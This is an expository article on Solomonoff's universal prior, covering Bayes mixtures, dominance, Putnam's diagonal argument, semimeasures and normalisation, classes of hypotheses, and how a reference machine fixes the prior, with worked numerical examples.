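# Solomonoff's universal prior: what a reference machine, Occam's razor and Pareto optimality each determine

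## Background: predicting a sequence with a weighted mixture of hypotheses

Solomonoff's universal prior assigns a probability to every finite sequence of symbols before any of the symbols arrive. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) introduced it in the early 1960s as part of a general theory of prediction. It is defined using a universal computer, an idealised machine that can run any program. The probability of a sequence is the chance that this computer's output begins with that sequence when tosses of a fair coin supply its input. Sequences with short programs are therefore more probable than sequences with only long ones. The prior serves as an ideal in the philosophy of induction and the theory of machine learning, although no real program can compute it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed AIXI, an idealised agent, around it.

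The underlying problem is sequential prediction. Symbols arrive one at a time, and before each one a predictor must give a probability for every symbol that could come next. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) lists familiar examples, such as predicting tomorrow's weather from the weather so far, continuing the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16 in an intelligence test, and estimating the chance that the sun will fail to rise. In this setting, the predictions do not affect the sequence. Problems in which the predictor's actions change what comes next need additional theory.

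It is not certain how much of inductive reasoning can be framed as sequence prediction. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, holds that every inductive inference problem can be. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg is more cautious in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), where he considers the set-up universal only to the extent that other learning problems can be coded into it.

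### Measures, hypotheses and mixtures

A predictor needs a rule that covers every possible past, and a probability measure supplies one. Write ρ(x) for the probability that the whole endless sequence begins with the finite string x. For sequences of 0s and 1s, ρ is a measure if it meets two conditions:

ρ(empty string) = 1, and ρ(x0) + ρ(x1) = ρ(x) for every string x.

The second condition means that the probabilities of x's two continuations add up to the probability of x. After seeing x, we predict that the next symbol is a with probability ρ(a | x) = ρ(xa)/ρ(x). Multiplying the successive predictions for the symbols of x gives ρ(x), so a measure and a prediction rule determine each other, at least where no string has probability zero. The simplest example is the uniform measure, which describes a fair coin. It gives each string of length n the probability 2^(−n), so the next symbol is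 a 1 with probability 1/2 whatever came before.

In this theory, a hypothesis is one such measure, usually written ν. It can be deterministic, in which case it assigns probability 1 to every beginning of a single sequence, such as 010101…, and 0 to everything else. It can also be only partly deterministic. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, describe a source whose even-numbered digits are those of π and whose odd-numbered digits are random. The true hypothesis, which generates the data, is written μ.

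Anyone who knew μ would simply predict with it. For weather, stock prices or sunrises nobody does. The Bayesian way round this is to draw up a list of candidate hypotheses, finite or countably infinite, give each a positive weight w(ν), and predict with the weighted sum

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), where the weights add up to at most 1.

This sum is a Bayes mixture. One can read w(ν) as the initial degree of belief in ν, and ξ(x) as the resulting degree of belief that the data will begin with x.

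The mixture learns through its weights. When a symbol a arrives after x, the weight of each hypothesis changes by the rule

new weight of ν = old weight of ν × ν(a | x) / ξ(a | x).

After each observed symbol, a hypothesis gains weight if it gave that symbol a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave it a lower one. The next prediction is the average of the hypotheses' predictions under the new weights. This average equals ξ(xa)/ξ(x), so computing the ratio from the original sum already includes the updating.

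### Two coins

Suppose someone picks one of two bent coins and tosses it repeatedly, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The first coin lands heads with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4. The forecaster does not know which coin was picked and starts with a weight of 1/2 on each. Before the first toss, the mixture gives a 1 the probability 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 1/2.

Then a 1 comes up. This outcome had probability 3/4 under the second coin and 1/2 under the mixture, so the second coin's weight grows by a factor of 1.5, from 1/2 to 3/4. The first coin's weight drops to 1/4. The probability of another 1 is now 1/4 × 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 0.625. The table continues the example.

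| Tosses so far | Weight of first coin | Weight of second coin | Probability that the next toss is a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 111 | 0.036 | 0.964 | 0.732 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the second coin by 3 and each 0 divides them by 3, so only the surplus of 1s over 0s affects the odds. If the second coin is the real one, the surplus tends to grow and the predicted probability of a 1 rises towards 0.75, without the forecaster having to decide which coin it is.

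The starting weights affect the predictions. With 0.9 on the first coin and 0.1 on the second, the probability of a 1 after a single 1 would be 0.375 instead of 0.625. But two more 1s than 0s would exactly cancel the nine-to-one difference in starting weights, and after a few dozen tosses the two forecasters' predictions would be hard to tell apart. The starting weights matter more with infinitely many hypotheses, because some hypotheses must start with weights so small that they have little effect on the predictions until a great deal of data has come in.

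One property of mixtures does most of the mathematical work in what follows. Since ξ(x) is a sum of terms and none of them is negative, throwing away all the terms but one can only make it smaller:

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x), for every string x and every hypothesis ν on the list.

This property is called dominance. In the coin example, the mixture gives every run of tosses at least half the probability that the true coin gives it, however long the run. For the run 11, the mixture gives 5/16 and the second coin gives 9/16. The uniform measure has no such guarantee. It gives n heads in a row the probability 2^(−n), while a coin that always lands heads gives them probability 1, so the ratio between the two doubles with every toss. Hutter remarks that dominance is all he needs for his bounds, apart from one proof.

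### Occam, Epicurus and the starting weights

Bayes' rule determines how the weights change, but not the initial weights or which hypotheses to include. According to what Sterkenburg describes as the establishment view among Bayesians, these choices cannot be settled once and for all, because a prior expresses inductive assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others. On this view there is no universal prior, but Solomonoff's theory is meant to provide one.

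For a finite list, Laplace's principle of indifference gives every hypothesis the same weight if nothing favours one over another, as with the two coins. This fails on an infinite list because equal positive weights add up to infinity, however small they are. The weights must therefore shrink towards zero along the list, and someone has to decide which hypotheses get the larger weights.

Two old maxims bear on that decision. Epicurus (about 342–270 BC) held that one should keep every hypothesis that is consistent with the data. Occam's razor, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is usually read today as the advice to choose the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) turns both maxims into conditions on a prior. The condition from Epicurus is that every hypothesis has a probability above zero. A hypothesis that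 starts at zero stays there, even if it is true, because the update rule only multiplies its probability. The condition from Occam is that simpler hypotheses get higher probabilities.

Taken literally, the maxims conflict, because Occam's keeps a single hypothesis and Epicurus's keeps all of them. A mixture is a compromise that keeps every hypothesis but gives simpler ones more weight. Neither maxim determines how much more. If the hypotheses are listed from the simplest upwards, the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on satisfy both conditions. So do 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which fall far more slowly and leave much more weight for complicated hypotheses. Ordering the hypotheses also requires a definition of simplicity, which Solomonoff's theory bases on computers.

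### Programs as descriptions

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is a finite set of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. It may run forever on some inputs without giving an answer, and no general method can tell in advance which inputs those are. A universal Turing machine takes a description of any other machine, together with that machine's input, and imitates it. There are infinitely many universal machines, partly because there are infinitely many ways to code the descriptions.

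A short program for an object is a short description of it. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a string that can be described as "32 repetitions of '01'", whereas a patternless string of the same length presumably has no description shorter than itself. Turning program lengths into probabilities requires the programs to be self-delimiting. This means that the machine reads its input from left to right and can tell from the program alone where the program ends, so no complete program is the beginning of another, as with the four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111.

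The Kraft inequality states that, for any self-delimiting set of programs, the sum of 2^(−length) over all the programs is at most 1. If each bit of input comes from a fair coin, a particular program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ). No program is a prefix of another, so at most one of them can turn up, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot add to more than 1. The four programs above give 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8, which is exactly 1. If every binary string were a program, the sum would be infinite, because the 2^n strings of each length n would together contribute 1.

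The prefix complexity K of an object is the length in bits of its shortest self-delimiting program on a chosen universal machine. For a hypothesis ν, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν's probabilities. By the Kraft inequality, the values 2^(−K(ν)) sum to at most 1, so they can serve as the weights of a mixture. Hutter favours these weights. K is not computable. Running all programs in parallel and recording the shortest one that has produced the object so far gives successively better upper bounds on K, but a shorter program that is still running may yet produce the object.

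Monotone machines suit sequences that go on forever, unlike programs that print an answer and halt. A monotone machine reads its input bits in one direction, writes output bits as it goes, and can't change a bit it has written, so more input can only extend the output. If the input bits are fair coin flips, the machine produces a random sequence, and the probability it assigns to a string x is the chance that the output begins with x. For a universal machine U, this probability is M_U(x), the universal prior.

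Such machines can stop printing, so the probabilities of a string's two continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string itself. Suppose a machine reads one random bit. If the bit is 0, it prints 1s forever, and if the bit is 1, it prints a single 1 and stops. The output begins with 1 with probability 1, with 11 with probability 1/2, and with 10 with probability 0, so the two continuations of the string 1 have a total probability of only 1/2. A semimeasure allows this because it requires only that ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x), where a measure requires equality. Sterkenburg is unconvinced by attempts to interpret the missing probability, for example as the chance that the world ends, and treats semimeasures primarily as a formal necessity.

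One cannot in general compute these probabilities, but one can approximate them from below. To do this, one runs the machine on more and more inputs for longer and longer, and adds 2^(−length) for each minimal input whose output is found to begin with x. The running total never decreases and converges to the correct value, but one cannot tell at any stage how much is still missing. Functions that a program can approximate in this way are called lower semicomputable.

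### From Solomonoff to Hutter

Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago, where he took courses from Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who wanted to found probability on logic alone. He spent the summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. Gács and Vitányi recount a conversation there with John McCarthy, one of the organisers, who thought every mathematical problem could be put in the form "given a machine and a desired output, find an input that yields it". Solomonoff objected that predicting how a sequence continues did not fit that form. McCarthy suggested that if a machine printed the known part of the sequence and kept going, what it printed next might be a reasonable extrapolation.

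Solomonoff proposed much the same idea in a 1960 technical report. He assigned probability 2^(−n) to a sequence whose shortest binary description has n digits, where a description is a program for a general-purpose computer. The programs were not yet self-delimiting, so the sum over all strings was infinite, and he added a factor that shrank with length to correct this. He gave a fuller account in a two-part article. The first part, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff 1964), set out four models of prediction, including a Bayesian scheme whose prior probabilities depend on the lengths of the inputs a universal Turing machine needs to produce the sequence. In the abstract, he wrote that he thought it likely but not certain that the first model was equivalent to the other three, and that he presented few rigorous results.

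The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov reached the same notion of complexity independently in 1963–64, with information and randomness in mind. It became known by his name, although he credited Solomonoff from 1968 onward. His student Leonid Levin made the prior rigorous in work of 1970 and 1971. In *The Complexity of Finite Objects*, Zvonkin and Levin defined a "process" as an algorithm in which a longer input can only extend the output, and studied the probabilities that such processes generate from coin tosses. Levin proved that these include a universal one, which dominates all the others up to constant factors, and that no computable measure dominates all the computable measures in this way. Zvonkin and Levin suggested that the universal one corresponds to the intuitive idea of "a priori probability", but noted that its incomputability was an obstacle to using it as a foundation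 for statistics.

According to Gács and Vitányi, Levin wanted a framework for complexity and randomness rather than a repair of Solomonoff's theory, and he found the informal style of the 1964 article hard to follow. Solomonoff welcomed the new formalism, but it bothered him that the prior was only a semimeasure, and he kept rescaling it into a proper measure for the rest of his life. In 1978 he used Levin's dominance property to prove that the prior's predictions converge to those of any computable source.

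Starting around 2000, Hutter extended the theory beyond bits and squared errors by proving bounds for any finite alphabet and any bounded loss. He also asked whether some other predictor could do better, which led him to Pareto optimality and to an argument from Occam's razor for the weights 2^(−K(ν)). With AIXI, he applied the prior to action as well as prediction.

Hutter's 2006 paper calls Solomonoff's choice of hypotheses and prior "unique" in the abstract but "essentially unique" in the introduction. The qualification matters because there are infinitely many such priors, and the phrase "the universal prior" does not by itself identify one of them. Zvonkin and Levin proved that *a* universal semimeasure exists, and called it larger than any other only up to a multiplicative constant. Gács and Vitányi begin with a probability that depends on the machine, then fix one suitable machine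 and drop it from the notation. Sterkenburg describes a whole class of such priors, generated by varying the universal machine or, equivalently, the weights in a mixture, and points out that two members of the class can make different predictions.

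## Choosing the class of hypotheses

A Bayes mixture has guarantees only for the hypotheses in its class, and a larger class weakens the assumption that the true hypothesis is among them. Dominance holds for any countable class, however large, but a larger class can make the mixture harder to compute, or even to approximate. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, compares classes by how computable a prior can be if it dominates every member of the class.

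### All computable measures

The obvious candidates are the computable measures, whose probabilities a program can calculate to any desired accuracy. There are only countably many programs, so in principle one can list these measures and mix over them. Sterkenburg points out that Solomonoff included this mixture among the models in his 1964 article and already noted that it was not computable. If a computable measure generates the data, the mixture's predictions converge to the correct probabilities with probability 1.

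How much this assumes about the world is debatable. Hutter considers the assumption very weak, arguing that all valid physical theories are computable to arbitrary precision. Sterkenburg finds such a claim about nature hard to evaluate, and cites the statistician Mark Schervish's quip that, as far as he knows, nature does not share statisticians' computability restrictions.

One can avoid the claim by treating each computable measure as a method a forecaster might use, rather than as a possible source of the data. Suppose a forecaster who gave probability p to the symbol that came up loses −log₂ p points. By dominance, the mixture's total loss on any sequence exceeds that of a method ν by at most −log₂ w(ν). For a method with weight 1/1024, the excess is at most 10 points, however long the sequence. Forecasters can only use methods they can compute, so the mixture does about as well as any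 method available to them, although they cannot compute the mixture itself.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published a critique of Carnap's inductive logic. Putnam set two conditions for a universal method of prediction, namely that it should eventually detect every computable pattern and that it should itself be computable. He proved that no method meets both. His proof was somewhat involved, but Sterkenburg gives a short version. Take any computable predictor and build a sequence against it:

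1. Compute the probabilities that the predictor gives to 0 and to 1 as the first symbol. They add up to 1, so at least one of them is no greater than 1/2. Write down that symbol, choosing 0 in a tie.
2. Show the predictor what you have written so far, compute its probabilities for the next symbol, and again write down one that has probability at most 1/2.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

Since the predictor is a program, this recipe is also a program, so the sequence is computable. Yet the predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the sequence.

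Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. If k of the first n symbols were 1s, the rule gives probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next symbol is a 1. The recipe produces 010101… against this rule, which gives the first six symbols the probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7. A more sophisticated predictor would soon learn the alternating pattern, but the recipe would produce a different sequence against it.

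The argument also rules out dominance. A computable measure gives the first n symbols of its own diagonal sequence a probability of at most 2^(−n), while the hypothesis that predicts this sequence gives them probability 1. The measure therefore can't keep its probability above a fixed fraction of the hypothesis's as n grows. A program cannot always tell which of two real numbers is smaller, so Hutter has the program pick the symbol that looks less probable at accuracy ε. The bound becomes (1/2 + ε)^n, which still shrinks to zero.

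The mixture over all computable measures dominates each of them, so it cannot be computable. The obstacle is that no program can list exactly the computable measures, because no program can recognise which programs give an answer for every string.

### Semimeasures and the universal element

Sterkenburg explains that the same difficulty arises for functions on whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … that give an answer for every input. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be such a function, but it would differ from each fₙ at the input n, so it could not be on the list. The contradiction disappears if functions may be undefined for some inputs. The list can then include every program, and the program for g, say number k, runs forever on the input k.

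Levin's framework does the same for probabilities by admitting monotone machines that may stop printing. The semimeasures that these machines produce from coin flips are exactly the lower semicomputable ones. A program can list all monotone machines, so one can build a universal machine U that reads a self-delimiting code for a number i and then imitates machine i on the rest of its input. If the code for i is c(i) bits long, coin flips produce it with probability 2^(−c(i)), and therefore

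M_U(x) = Σ 2^(−c(i)) · νᵢ(x),

where νᵢ is the semimeasure of machine i. All the weights are positive, so M_U dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. U is itself a monotone machine, so M_U also belongs to the class.

Putnam's recipe does not work against M_U because it requires knowing which symbol has a probability of at most 1/2. Someone approximating M_U from below can discover that a value exceeds a given number, but not that it will stay below that number. The diagonal sequence still exists, but no program prints it, so M_U's failure to predict it does not violate Putnam's first condition.

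### The predictions are harder to compute than the prior

A forecaster needs the conditional probability M_U(xa)/M_U(x), not just M_U(x). During the approximation, the numerator and denominator both grow, so their ratio can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that these conditional probabilities are not lower semicomputable. They are only limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right value, but no one can tell how far off the current guess is or in which direction.

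Sterkenburg has a shorter proof. Suppose the predictions were lower semicomputable. We could then take longer and longer runs of 1s and approximate from below the probability of another 1 after each, until one of the approximations exceeds 1/2. This must happen eventually, because 111… is computable and the predictor learns every computable sequence. We write down that run of 1s followed by a 0, then do the same with a new run of 1s after the 0, and so on forever. Each search ends, since a sequence that finishes with endless 1s is also computable. The whole sequence is therefore computable, but just before each of the infinitely many 0s the predictor gives a 1 a probability above 1/2. So its predictions do not converge, which contradicts the assumption that it learns every computable sequence. If the predictions are only limit-computable, the construction fails because an approximation above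 1/2 may later fall back below it.

It is unclear how much limit computability helps. Leike and Hutter require it of any ideal model because it is the highest level that an ordinary machine can approach. Sterkenburg replies that an actual forecaster has to stop approximating and give a number. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the predictor is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule does, the forecaster cannot actually carry out the method.

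### Missing probability and normalisation

Because some programs print x and then nothing more, M_U's predictions for the symbol after x add up to less than 1. Some researchers interpret the shortfall as a chance of death or as a degree of ignorance. Solomonoff's normalisation removes it by dividing by the total for the two continuations:

M_norm(a | x) = M_U(xa) / (M_U(x0) + M_U(x1)).

Suppose M_U gives x the probability 0.10, x0 the probability 0.03 and x1 the probability 0.06. After x, M_U then predicts a 0 with probability 0.3 and a 1 with probability 0.6. Dividing these by their sum gives the normalised predictions, 1/3 and 2/3. The normalised version, M_norm, is a proper measure and is never smaller than M_U, so it dominates everything that M_U dominates.

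However, M_norm is no longer lower semicomputable. The probability a measure gives to x is 1 minus the total for all other strings of the same length, so a program that approximates all the probabilities from below can also approximate them from above. Any lower semicomputable measure is therefore computable, and M_norm is not, by Putnam's argument. M_norm is still limit-computable, and so are its predictions. Normalisation makes the prior harder to compute but not the predictions, which were already limit-computable.

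Most results hold for both the plain and the normalised prior. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) found an exception in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, using sequences in which every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and need not come from any computable source. Classification has the same structure when labels follow a simple rule but the inputs do not. On some of these sequences, the probability that the plain prior gives to the correct copied bit fails to converge to 1. With the normalised prior it always converges to 1, for this and any other computable sub-pattern.

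The 2011 proof relied on an unpublished theorem that its authors knew from private communication. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) instead obtained error bounds through a game between two players. They also found that the error on the copied bits tends to zero, but so slowly on some sequences that the errors add up to infinity. They suspect that the plain predictions fail for some universal semimeasures and not for others.

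Counting only the programs that print forever also removes the shortfall. Leike and Hutter call the result the measure mixture and prove that, for some universal machines, it is not even limit-computable.

### Still larger classes

Since the predictions of M_U are limit-computable, one might mix over all limit-computable measures. Hutter repeats Putnam's diagonal construction with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. The functions computable with this oracle are exactly the limit-computable ones, and Hutter concludes that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures. Their mixture exists, but it is not limit-computable. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that the same obstruction occurs for every deterministic oracle.

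There are useful classes in between. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) introduced the cumulatively enumerable semimeasures. A semimeasure belongs to this class if, for each string x, the total probability of x and all strings after it in alphabetical order is lower semicomputable. The probability of x is the difference between two such totals, so it is limit-computable but may not be lower semicomputable. The corresponding machines may revise their output, provided that each revision moves it later in the alphabetical order.

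The freedom to revise output matters for the digits of Ω, the probability that a universal machine halts when its input is random. A program can approximate Ω from below but cannot determine when a digit is final. A monotone machine therefore needs a program of about n bits to print the first n digits, while a machine that can revise its output needs only on the order of log n bits. Schmidhuber proved that the larger class also contains a member that dominates the rest. *The New AI* recommends this member over Solomonoff's prior to anyone interested in limit-computable priors, because it dominates more and is still limit-computable. But this reasoning doesn't determine a final class, since, according to Hutter, there is no largest class that a limit-computable semimeasure can dominate.

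Another option is to let the oracle answer some questions at random. A reflective oracle answers whether a machine prints a 1 with probability greater than p, even if that machine consults the oracle itself. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. For example, a machine might ask whether its own probability of printing a 1 exceeds 1/2, then print a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine prints a 1 with probability 1/2 and there is no contradiction.

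The oracle also fills in the probability lost when machines fail to halt, so every hypothesis in this class is a proper measure. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem (2016)* contains a proof that a Bayes mixture over the class, completed in the same way, belongs to the class and dominates every hypothesis in it. Kusum uses this to improve on the results for copied bits. One hypothesis in the class copies on the even positions and uses the mixture's predictions on the odd ones. The mixture dominates this hypothesis, so the mixture's total logarithmic loss on the copied bits is finite. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so with a suitable oracle these predictions are no less computable than those of M_U. The class depends on the choice of oracle.

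| Class of hypotheses | Does one member dominate the class? | How computable a dominating prior can be |
|---|---|---|
| Computable measures | No | Lower semicomputable |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasures | Yes | Lower semicomputable |
| Cumulatively enumerable semimeasures | Yes | Limit-computable |
| Limit-computable semimeasures | No | Not even limit-computable |
| Measures computable with a fixed reflective oracle | Yes | Computable with that oracle |

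### Is the plain mixture enough?

Sterkenburg questions whether the move to semimeasures gains anything. If a universal predictor need not be computable, the mixture over computable measures is enough. It is simpler to define, and its predictions add up to 1. He also finds it more natural to assume that the data come from a computable measure than from a semicomputable semimeasure. A semimeasure allows the data to stop, although the original problem was to predict an endless sequence.

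Proponents of the larger class, such as Hutter (2009) in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, appeal to Epicurus's principle of keeping every hypothesis consistent with the data, although stopping at computable hypotheses already relies on Occam's razor. This appeal is weaker than it looks because every lower semicomputable measure is computable, so the larger class adds no proper measures, only hypotheses under which the data may stop.

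The additions can even make predictions worse. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (Milovanov, 2020) describes a semimeasure that predicts every 0 in a particular random sequence of coin flips with certainty, although the correct probability is 1/2. A universal mixture that gives this semimeasure a weight close to 1 also predicts badly on that sequence. Such failures have probability zero under the true measure, so they do not contradict the convergence theorem. Milovanov avoids them by predicting with the single computable measure that best explains the data so far.

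Computability gives the proponents a better argument. Hutter wants the mixture to be computable in at least some weak sense, to stay within constructive mathematics, and a program can approximate M_U from below. However, the plain mixture can also be computable in a weak sense. With a halting oracle, one can test a candidate program on all strings of length 1, then length 2, and so on, and switch to fair coin flips from the first length at which it fails to behave like a measure. Doing this for every program lists exactly the computable measures. With weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on along this list, the mixture is limit-computable, and so are its predictions, just like those of M_U.

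The smaller class is therefore enough if the only goal is to predict data from computable sources. The larger class has the advantage that its mixture can be approximated from below and is also the output distribution of a single machine fed with coin flips.

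## Fixing a reference machine and reading off the prior

Fixing the class of hypotheses still leaves infinitely many mixtures over it, one for each choice of weights. In Solomonoff's definition, the choice of a universal monotone machine U determines which mixture is the prior.

As before, U reads the code of another machine and then imitates that machine. Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, uses as the code of a monotone machine T its table of rules, written as a self-delimiting binary string ⟨T⟩. With q for the rest of the input,

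U(⟨T⟩q) = T(q).

If the input does not begin with a table, U prints nothing. Hutter calls this U the reference machine.

### The sum over minimal programs

M_U(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x when the input bits are fair coin flips. To calculate it, we need the beginnings of the input that lead U to print x. A finite string p is a minimal program for x if U has read exactly p, and nothing more, when it writes the last symbol of x. It may go on reading and printing afterwards. With ℓ(p) for the length of p,

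M_U(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all minimal programs p for x.

The sum equals the probability because every endless input that makes U print x begins with exactly one minimal program for x, which consists of the bits U has read when it writes the last symbol of x. The minimal programs are therefore mutually exclusive, and their probabilities add. If the sum also included non-minimal programs, it would be infinite, because every extension of p would count.

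*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that calling a program "minimal" means only that no shorter beginning of it is enough to produce the required output. A program of a million bits can therefore be minimal, although it contributes almost nothing to the sum.

Fixing U determines whether each string p is a minimal program for x. The sum therefore has a single real value for each x, which makes the prior M_U unique by definition. No program can compute M_U, but it is still well defined, as is the halting probability Ω.

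The values depend on every detail of U, including how it encodes tables of rules. Hutter asks for a "canonical" encoding without specifying one, so his definition does not yet give a number even for M_U(1). Researchers can usually leave such details open because, according to *Realism about the external world* (2026), all theorems of algorithmic information theory hold for every choice of U.

### A toy machine

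We can work out the prior of a very small machine by hand. The machine below has only three instructions, so it is not universal.

| Code word at the start of the input | What the machine does next |
|---|---|
| 0 | Prints 1s forever |
| 10 | Copies the rest of the input to the output |
| 110 | Prints 01 repeatedly |

If the input begins with 111, the machine prints nothing. Let M be its prior. The string 1 has two minimal programs. One is 0, after which the machine prints 1s without reading any further. The other is 101, which consists of the copying instruction and a 1 to copy. Therefore

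M(1) = 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625.

The minimal programs for 11 are 0 and 1011, so M(11) = 1/2 + 1/16 = 0.5625. After a 1, the probability of another 1 is 0.5625/0.625 = 0.9. Other short strings work the same way:

| String x | Minimal programs | M(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 110 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0, 101 | 0.625 |
| 00 | 1000 | 0.0625 |
| 01 | 1001, 110 | 0.1875 |
| 10 | 1010 | 0.0625 |
| 11 | 0, 1011 | 0.5625 |

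We can get the same numbers from a Bayes mixture. The code word 0 turns up with probability 1/2, and the machine then behaves like the hypothesis that every symbol is a 1. The code word 10 turns up with probability 1/4, and copying fair coin flips produces fair coin flips. The code word 110 turns up with probability 1/8 and leads to 010101…. Hence

M(x) = 1/2 · (all 1s)(x) + 1/4 · (fair coin)(x) + 1/8 · (alternating)(x).

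After a 1, Bayes' rule changes the three weights to 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The next prediction is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9, as before. The initial weights add up to 7/8 because the remaining 1/8 is the probability of the input 111, which produces no output.

The copying instruction differs in kind from the other two. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) distinguishes deterministic programs, which have a fixed output, from samplers, which keep reading the input as a source of randomness. Samplers let a deterministic machine include random hypotheses such as a fair coin.

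Troiani and Murfet also construct samplers for statistical models with continuous parameters, such as a coin with an unknown bias. The sampler picks a region of parameter values at random, narrows it as it produces data, and generates each new symbol from the centre of the current region. Under conditions that include a positive lower bound on the probability of every outcome, the sampler's probability for any data differs from the full Bayesian model's by a factor of at most about 5.2, however much data there is. A single code word can therefore represent a whole continuous model, up to that factor.

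The toy machine is not universal because it cannot imitate, for example, a machine that prints 001001…. Once n is at least 2, only its copying instruction can produce the first n symbols of that sequence, and it does so with probability 1/4 × 2^(−n). A hypothesis that predicts the sequence with certainty gives those symbols probability 1, so the ratio between the two probabilities grows without bound as n increases. A universal machine can imitate every monotone machine because it has a code word for each one.

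### From weights back to a machine

For a universal machine, too, we can group the minimal programs by their code words. This gives the formula from the previous section, where M_U is a universal mixture that gives machine i the weight 2^(−c(i)), and c(i) is the length of the machine's code word. Every universal machine therefore gives a universal mixture. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove the converse, so the priors M_U and the universal mixtures form the same class. Earlier work had shown only that the two kinds of prior agree up to constant factors.

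The proof of the converse turns an arbitrary universal mixture into a machine. A code word of length k supplies a weight of 2^(−k), but the weights of a mixture need not be powers of 1/2, so one hypothesis may need several code words. Suppose we want weights of 3/8 on "all 1s", 1/4 on the fair coin and 3/8 on the alternating sequence. Since 3/8 = 1/4 + 1/8, we let the code words 00 and 010 both mean "print 1s forever", and 10 and 011 both mean "print 01 repeatedly". The remaining code word, 11, means "copy the input". No code word is the beginning of another, and each hypothesis gets the required weight.

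Wood and colleagues do the same for an infinite list, where a program may only be able to approximate the weights from below:

1. Approximate each weight w(i) from below, and write every increase as a sum of powers of 1/2. A weight of 1/3, for example, can become 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on.
2. Assign a code word of length k to each power 2^(−k) as it appears. All the powers together add up to at most 1, and a converse of the Kraft inequality, the Kraft–Chaitin theorem, guarantees that a program can always find a suitable code word without changing earlier ones.
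3. Build a machine that reads one of these code words and then imitates the monotone machine for the corresponding hypothesis on the rest of the input.

Coin flips now select hypothesis i with total probability w(i), so the new machine's prior is the mixture we started with.

Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, noticed a gap in this proof. To be universal, the new machine must be able to imitate every monotone machine. Step 3 guarantees a machine for every hypothesis, but different machines can have identical output probabilities, so some machines might be missing. The worry is justified because Sterkenburg shows that every M_U is also the prior of some non-universal machine. Such a machine needs far longer programs than U for some strings, but it has enough of them to give the same total probability.

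The repair uses any known universal machine V. Its prior is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it is one of the hypotheses in the mixture. For that hypothesis, the new machine imitates V itself. This leaves the probabilities unchanged and lets the new machine imitate every other machine through V.

The equality fails only for the empty string. Every output begins with the empty string, so M_U as Wood and colleagues define it gives that string probability 1. A universal mixture gives it less than 1, because some semimeasures in the class do. Wood and colleagues therefore compare the two kinds of prior only on non-empty strings.

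By the theorem, fixing a machine and fixing the weights are two ways of making the same choice. Averaging the priors of all universal machines does not avoid this choice. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves that such averages, with positive, lower semicomputable weights, form the same class as the priors themselves. Each average is therefore the prior of a single universal machine, and choosing the average's weights amounts to choosing that machine.

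However, the prior does not determine the weights. Suppose the list contains hypotheses A, B and C, where C is the equal mixture of A and B. Weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 on A, B and C then give the same predictions as 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4, since both amount to half A and half B. The class of lower semicomputable semimeasures contains many such mixtures. Sterkenburg uses this freedom to show that one can write any M_U as a mixture over any standard list of the hypotheses, with computable weights that add up to exactly 1.

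### Two priors from one machine

Although the two classes are identical, M_U and Hutter's universal mixture ξ_U, defined with the same U, need not be equal. ξ_U weights the i-th semimeasure on the list by 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the prefix complexity of the number i, while M_U weights it by 2^(−c(i)).

If the code word for machine i spells out i in binary, the code word for machine 2^1000 is more than 1,000 bits long. But a short program can compute 2^1000, so K(2^1000) is likely to be much smaller, and ξ_U gives this entry on the list a much larger weight.

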